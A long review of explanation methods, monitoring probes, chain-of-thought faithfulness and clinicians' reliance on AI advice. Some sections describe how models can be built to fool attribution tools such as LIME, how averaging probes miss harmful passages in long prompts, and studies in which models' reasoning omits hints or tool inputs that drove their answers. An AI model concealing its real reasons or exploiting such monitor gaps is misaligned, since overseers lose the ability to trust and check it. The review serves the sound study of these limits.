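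People use Shapley values to predict the effect of small changes, although it is fair to argue that the values compare a case with the average and were never meant for this. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the study's measure of survival.

Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the markers between X-rays. A guarantee can take many runs. For example, if the output cannot change too abruptly, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%.

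*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, and Lean, a proof checker, has verified the proof. When features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every feature). In the x₁ and x₂ example, one training run could produce a model that uses x₁ and the next a model that uses x₂. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model, and keeping the ranking stable would mean calling the features tied, which leaves it incomplete.

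In a survey of 77 public datasets, the ranking of inputs by influence was unstable in 68%. For example, suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the lender retrains the model on the same data, the main reason it gives rejected applicants may switch from one to the other.

Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right values for each model and that the instability comes from training. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. This makes the ranking stable, but for a hospital that uses just one of those models, the ranking would describe the group rather than the hospital's own model. The disagreement between the models' attributions may be more useful to the hospital, because it shows which features the training data cannot separate, and so where a shift could make equally accurate models diverge.

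### Models built to look harmless

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also means that a developer can build a model that depends on a feature near a given input even though the feature's attribution is zero. A vendor could use this to hide a shortcut, or a lender to hide discrimination.

LIME can be very simple to trick because it greys out parts of an image, and real X-rays don't contain grey squares. A developer could write a program that diagnoses from the lung if it finds a grey square and from the marker if it does not. Nearly all of LIME's altered copies contain grey squares, so the explanation would give almost all the weight to the lung, even though every real diagnosis would come from the marker. Interventional Shapley values have a similar weakness, because they also depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Saliency maps can be manipulated too, and the 2018 paper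 by Adebayo and colleagues cites two groups that had demonstrated attacks.

An auditor can make a shortcut harder to hide by using changes that look real. For example, swapping the markers between two genuine X-rays leaves no grey squares, so it would expose the shortcut in the program above. However, the auditor can only run this test after thinking of the marker as a possible shortcut.

### What an attribution can warn about

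Attribution does expose shortcuts in favourable conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who knows the two subjects can see that such words are irrelevant to both and the classifier would fail on posts from elsewhere.

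The SpRAy method is meant to make this less dependent on luck. It sorts the heat maps of many images into clusters, so that a person can look for odd strategies without checking every image. Delzer and Bender found that it performed poorly when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. They also found that correction methods based on explanations generally did better than other correction methods, so explanations can help developers repair a model once they know roughly what is wrong.

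Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation should be a claim that a test could prove wrong, and that it should still hold outside the training data. By that standard, a heat map that highlights the marker is a hypothesis, which someone can test by changing the marker and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

Even a faithful attribution explains how the model reached one output without showing whether that output is reliable in a new setting. In the pneumonia example, a patient may have a cloudy patch but the marker style that suggests no pneumonia. At both hospitals, the interventional Shapley values for the model's score are +1.39 for the patch and −2.94 for the marker. Yet the model's answer of no pneumonia is usually right for such patients at the training hospital and usually wrong at the new one.

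A radiologist could still reject that answer, because a metal marker is obviously not evidence about a lung. This check fails when the feature makes medical sense. At the hospital where COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, attributions for the extra alerts might well have pointed to fever, which would have seemed a good reason for them.

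## Reading a model's internals and its written reasoning

Feature attribution is an attempt to explain a model that is too complicated to read. Developers can avoid the problem by using a model that people can read in full. Otherwise, specialists can examine the numbers inside a complicated model, and users can read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer.

### Models simple enough to read

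Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts and hospitals should not use a "black box", a model nobody can read, when a readable one performs as well. Adding an explanation does not solve the problem, because no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would compute the same thing as the model, so nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

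An explanation can match a model's outputs without correctly describing how the model produced them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has studied, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions and still give defendants a false reason for them.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs. From records in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter alternative. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS finds such lists by minimising the share of errors plus a charge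 for length:

$$\frac{\text{misclassified cases}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

The short list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error in Broward County. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so this comparison alone does not show that short rules can match the best algorithms. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as accurately as standard machine learning methods. In a project on power failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and performance improved significantly after the team corrected those mistakes.

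This evidence is from 2018 or earlier and comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Rudin accepts that neural networks perform far better on images, and no three-rule list exists for reading X-rays.

Where a readable model is accurate enough, it has advantages for someone in a hurry. A judge can apply the list in seconds and see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Short lists also lead to fewer clerical mistakes. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three items.

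However, a rule can be easy to read and still depend on a spurious feature. The pneumonia model from the earlier example has only two weights, so anyone who read them would at least see that it relied on the metal marker. Rudin makes the same point about the network of Zech and colleagues, which picked up the word "portable" printed on some X-rays.

Prior offences are a sensible reason to expect another arrest. But if a second county's database counted traffic offences as prior offences, the list would start to flag many low-risk people, even though its rules had not changed.

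The same is true of printed probabilities. Rudin shows a points card for predicting arrest within three years of release, on which one point means a 50% risk and two points mean 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. If a change in policing halved everyone's odds, two points would mean a 58% risk, but the card would still give 73.1%. A judge can see from the card exactly what it takes into account, but a statistician needs recent local outcomes to check whether its percentages are still right.

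### What probes and sparse autoencoders do

Researchers study the internals of models that work with images or free text because rule lists cannot replace these models. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small model, each list has 2,304 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as its input. To build one, researchers run the language model on texts that they have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless requests, and record the activations x at one layer. Training then finds a weight for each activation, and the probe's output is a probability:

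$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe can predict only the property for which its training examples are labeled. Like any other classifier, it can also learn shortcuts from those examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has activations, with each concept as a direction in the space of activations and only a few concepts active at once. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE converts the activations x into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

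$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps most of z at zero:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The SAE learns a dictionary of directions, one for each number in z. These numbers are called latents, and an SAE for Gemma 2 2B can have 73,728 of them. A person or another language model names a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Running the SAE on a new text then produces a short list of active latents with names such as "mentions of living rooms".

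### Tests on out-of-distribution data

In three tests in 2025, classifiers built on a few meaningful latents mostly coped worse with new conditions than probes that use every activation. Researchers had hoped for the opposite, because the classifiers would have fewer chances to pick up spurious features.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. In ordinary conditions, the SAE classifiers beat the best simpler method on only 2.2% of the tasks. On eight tasks, the researchers also tested the classifiers under covariate shift, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often did worse on these tests than logistic regression on the activations.

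One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The French phrase did not activate the latent at all. The latent's name was too broad, although it fit the texts that people had looked at. Spurious latents seem to have been a smaller problem. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.02 on this task and 0.05 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

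Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to doctors also responds to men. Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly, and only data from a different source can show which is right.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new datasets that included new kinds of jailbreak (wording meant to bypass a model's safety training). Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents did well on data like the training set but distinctly worse on the new data. Retraining the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Harmful intent may not be a single concept inside the model, in which case the SAE could be working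 as intended. But a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction loses relevant information. The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research.

The third test, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), compared sparse autoencoder latents with linear probes at detecting whether a question can be answered. On familiar data, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. A few latents matched the probe on some, and both methods did badly on one.

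SAEs did help find faults in data. Smith and colleagues saw from the latents that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as closing brackets. They corrected this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes, since these might otherwise have learned the formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find that, in a dataset for telling AI text from human text, the AI text ended in a full stop more often. They could also have found this with logistic regression, but only by running the classifier on a large collection of other text and looking at what it responded to.

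### Probes and autoencoders in 2026

Newer work has weakened the case for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check an SAE's dictionary against them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four leading designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. This matters for distribution shift because a feature that is rare in the training data may be common in deployment.

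The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs fixed at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests. For example, they scored 0.87 on how easily their latents could be interpreted, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. So a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

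Linear probes and similar methods are now used commercially. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They need very little extra computation, because the language model computes the activations anyway. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

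A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it can miss a short passage about an attack in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens describe an attack and score 4 each, while every other token scores −0.5. The probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.4 and the alarm goes off. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage leaves the average at −0.49 and the alarm doesn't go off. Kramár and colleagues did better with a design that uses the highest scores instead of the average, though they also needed varied training data. Their most accurate system also passed the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

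Other results suggest that the type of shift matters a great deal. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model attaches a fact in the prompt to the wrong person or thing. The probes gave better warning of these errors than the model's own confidence in all six models, without retraining, when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. When they combined two of these changes, the probes kept their advantage in five of the six models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that small numerical differences between computers also do little harm to probes that read the prompt.

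New combinations of familiar concepts are harder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Linear probes and SAEs can fail when 1 and 3 appear together. A slower method that searches for the best set of concepts separately for each input succeeded in the example. Language models also gave poor medical advice on unusual combinations, so a probe could fail on the same cases as the model it monitors.

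A doctor with a few minutes can't use raw activations. If the developer supplies a probe, the doctor sees a warning or a score, which deserves about as much trust as a confidence score tested on similar patients. Specialists need access to the model's internals to train the probe, test it after a shift and check what a latent responds to.

### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is much easier for an outsider to use because it is in ordinary language. Researchers usually test its faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

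$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biases to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

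Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and similar hints. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size had little effect on it.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit, and the version of the model may have changed, so the higher score is not good evidence of progress. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that the method of judging also makes a large difference. The table gives faithfulness rates for the same answers under two methods. Under the lenient method, reasoning that matches certain key phrases counts as faithful, and a panel of three language models judges the rest. Under the strict method,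 Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Hint | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 88.4% | 79.4% |
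| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The methods differ in the professor row. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the strict judge did not find that the reasoning presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Rankings also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same hints and the same judge.

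Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. The search is crude, since words like "pattern" and "source" can occur for other reasons, but the word list alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

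### Hints that arrive through tools

In an advisory system, the influences that matter often come from retrieved documents rather than the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, gave 15 open-weight models information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. The information was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the views. They then checked whether the answer followed those views and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to them.

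In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the views. The difference between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The more practical measure is how often an answer follows the user's views without any record of it:

$$\text{unrecorded}=\text{share that follow}\times(1-\text{share of those recorded})$$

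If half of all answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records this for 60% of them, then 20% of all answers follow the user's views without a record of it. This share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages.

Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because their reasoning became less complete for messages.

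Gema and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect which answers had adapted to the user. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it was given the reasoning. The reasoning raised this by at most 0.02 when the information came from the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool.

These experiments concern opinions and preferences, so they don't show how often a model hides its reliance on a medication list. They also leave out the leading closed models of late 2026, which could do better or worse. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning will mention the retrieved record that determined its answer.

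### Reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning written afterwards

Acknowledging a hint is different from depending on the written steps. A model may need its steps to reach an answer, as in a long dose calculation where each line uses the result of the one before. Or it may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers produced such justifications on purpose in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) by giving models the correct answer and asking for convincing steps that led to it.

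Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. Mirtaheri and Belkin report a related result in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). Before a model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would use a hint, and these predictions were as good as those of a language model that read all of the reasoning afterwards.

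Hint tests may make written reasoning look less reliable than it is on harder problems. A hint gives the model an answer, so the model has little need to write out steps. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, it has to include at least some of the reasoning it actually uses. Young also notes that Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even if it is incomplete.

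A justification written afterwards can also be correct, and a reader can check it like any other argument. But the reader may mistake a good argument for a true account of the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people) and from utility (whether it helps them reach their goal).

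A doctor with a few minutes can check a model's written reasoning for visible mistakes, such as a wrong potassium value or a step that doesn't follow. The doctor can also ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving out a colleague's opinion or a doubtful record, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the omitted item probably influenced the answer, even if the written reasoning suggests otherwise, although answers can also vary by chance. A specialist can repeat this test over hundreds of cases to separate real influence from chance, and can edit the reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it.

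## How people use advice that may be wrong

A doctor can check a model's reasoning or ask the question again, but only after suspecting that something is wrong. Leaving the final decision to a person is a safeguard only if people notice mistakes. AHRQ, a US government agency for health care quality, calls this an assumption that "does not always hold true".

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Automation bias can lead to overreliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right, for example after seeing the system make a mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible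 AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. By that definition, a doctor who distrusts a system but accepts its wrong answer to save time is still overrelying on it.

### How a person and a model can do worse together

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 out of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone for 80. When the doctor sees the model's advice, they override 10% of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice. The second column of the table shows what happens if a shift lowers the model's accuracy to 60% while the doctor's skill and habits stay the same.

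| Per 100 patients | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone is right | 90 | 60 |
| Doctor alone is right | 80 | 80 |
| Errors the doctor adds by overriding correct advice | 9 | 6 |
| Errors the doctor removes by overriding wrong advice | 5 | 20 |
| Doctor with the model is right | 86 | 74 |

Before the shift, the doctor is five times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, but the doctor's final decisions are still worse than the model's. Correct advice is so common that overriding a tenth of it does more harm than overriding wrong advice does good. After the shift, the doctor's final decisions are better than the model's, but they would be better still without the model's advice.

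If a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of correct advice that the person overrides and w is the share of wrong advice that they override, the accuracy of the two together is:

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)\,w$$

A doctor who can override a model's yes-or-no advice will be more accurate than the model alone only if the doctor is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, where a is the model's accuracy. If a shift lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, this threshold falls from nine to 1.5. The same habits are therefore too sceptical before the shift and too trusting after it. To adjust them, the doctor would have to know that the model had got worse.

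### Average results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

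| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a person is most useful as a check on a model when they could do the job well without it.

The same researchers have since automated the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. It also slightly overstates the shortfall,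 because picking whichever scored higher in an experiment favours the one that was lucky. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies.

These averages have led some doctors to question whether a person should be involved at all. Medical Economics describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA that argues AI alone may soon give better care, at least in some areas, than doctors who use AI. That conclusion would be reasonable if the AI were consistently better. In the example above, the AI is better than the doctors before the shift but worse after it, so a hospital that had removed its doctors from the decision would be left with the worse of the two.

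### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that most experiments of this kind test the AI only on data like its training data. They recruited 1,296 people online for each of three tasks. Each person judged ten in-distribution cases and ten out-of-distribution cases, such as younger defendants when the AI had learned from older ones. The table shows accuracy when people and AI worked separately.

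| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, OOD | AI, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of release before trial? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is the profession of the person in this biography? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI did 7 to 13 points worse on the out-of-distribution cases. People also did about five points worse on the unfamiliar defendants, so the earlier example was optimistic in assuming that the shift would not affect the doctor's skill.

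People with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, but people did not significantly outperform the AI there either. In the release task, they agreed with wrong predictions less often on OOD cases than on familiar ones. The judgements of people who never saw the predictions also matched the AI's errors less often on OOD cases, so the lower agreement doesn't show that people could tell when the AI was failing.

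### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This resembles a distribution shift, because a system with a good record starts to fail.

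| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to wrong advice, not how often a real product would give it.

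An early trial of language models found the opposite problem, with doctors gaining almost nothing from a tool that could have helped them a great deal. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

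*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that tested overreliance. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

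Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, though nobody had to use it.

There is some contrary evidence from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients in ordinary practice. Researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. It did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, this test could miss a doctor accepting an occasional wrong suggestion, which can harm patients but would hardly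 change the notes as a whole.

### What explanations change

An explanation might help people catch errors by showing them that a model is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and about half of them saw image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. With a deliberately biased model, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

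The explanations clearly showed that the model used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This gives less reason to expect that a radiologist would reject a pneumonia diagnosis after seeing that it was based on a metal marker. On these figures, advice would do more harm than good overall if it were biased for more than about 28% of patients.

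Explanations also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was much more accurate than the people in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help. In one study, people scored 51% at spotting fake reviews, the AI scored 87%, and the two together scored 75%. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will raise their accuracy. For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were roughly equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive,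 or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, so a person and an AI together can outperform either alone when they make different mistakes. People who also saw highlighted words explaining the answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

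Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the same pattern with a modern language model. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 advised them based on both photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate advice based on each source, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The researchers call the share of correct final decisions "appropriate reliance".

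| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With advice by data type | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The last column rises because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all four groups, they overrode correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. Even the best group did worse than the AI alone.

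If these people kept the same habits while a shift made the AI less accurate, then by the earlier formula the fullest display would add five points when the AI is right 75% of the time and nothing when it is right about 47% of the time. Below that, the display would do harm.

Separate advice from the photographs and the specifications made almost no difference when the two assessments disagreed. When they agreed, people followed more of the correct advice (80%, up from 71%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25%, down from 37.5%). Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes, just as the AI weather models failed on the same record-breaking events.

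These results may explain why the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues appear to contradict each other. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from displaying explanations or confidence, while in the 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. If explanations mainly make people follow the AI more, they will help most where the AI performs better than its users.

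### Ways to reduce overreliance

A system can ask users for their own answer before it displays its advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) did this with doctors, who diagnosed 30 written cases, could revise each answer after seeing the AI's, and rated their trust in the AI after every case. When their trust was high, they went on to accept 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors who decided first therefore still made both kinds of error, but the study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how many errors this step prevents. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but required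 more effort.

**More time and counterarguments.** Srinivasan and Thomason also tried pauses that users could not skip, which reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Giving users reasons to doubt the AI when their trust was high, and reasons to believe it when their trust was low, cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. This result would be hard to reproduce in a hospital because the method depended on users reporting their trust, which the researchers could not estimate accurately from behaviour alone. Users also learned the correct answer after each case, while a doctor may wait months for it.

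**Evidence that is quick to check.** People seem to defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The time each check takes matters because most checks find no error. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a doctor who takes five minutes per check spends 50 minutes, on average, for every error found. At ten seconds per check, that falls to less than two minutes.

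Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an error easy to see. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% on book reviews but lowered it on the other two tasks. On their own, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so its mistakes were obvious. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically.

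A link to the laboratory result behind a recommendation is more useful to a doctor than a paragraph defending it, because the link lets the doctor check a fact about the patient, while the paragraph mostly describes how the model reached the recommendation. But Jabbour and colleagues' results show that quick access to a clue that the advice is wrong is not enough. The clinicians could see the highlighted bones, but they still had to realise that bone density was irrelevant and then make the diagnosis themselves.

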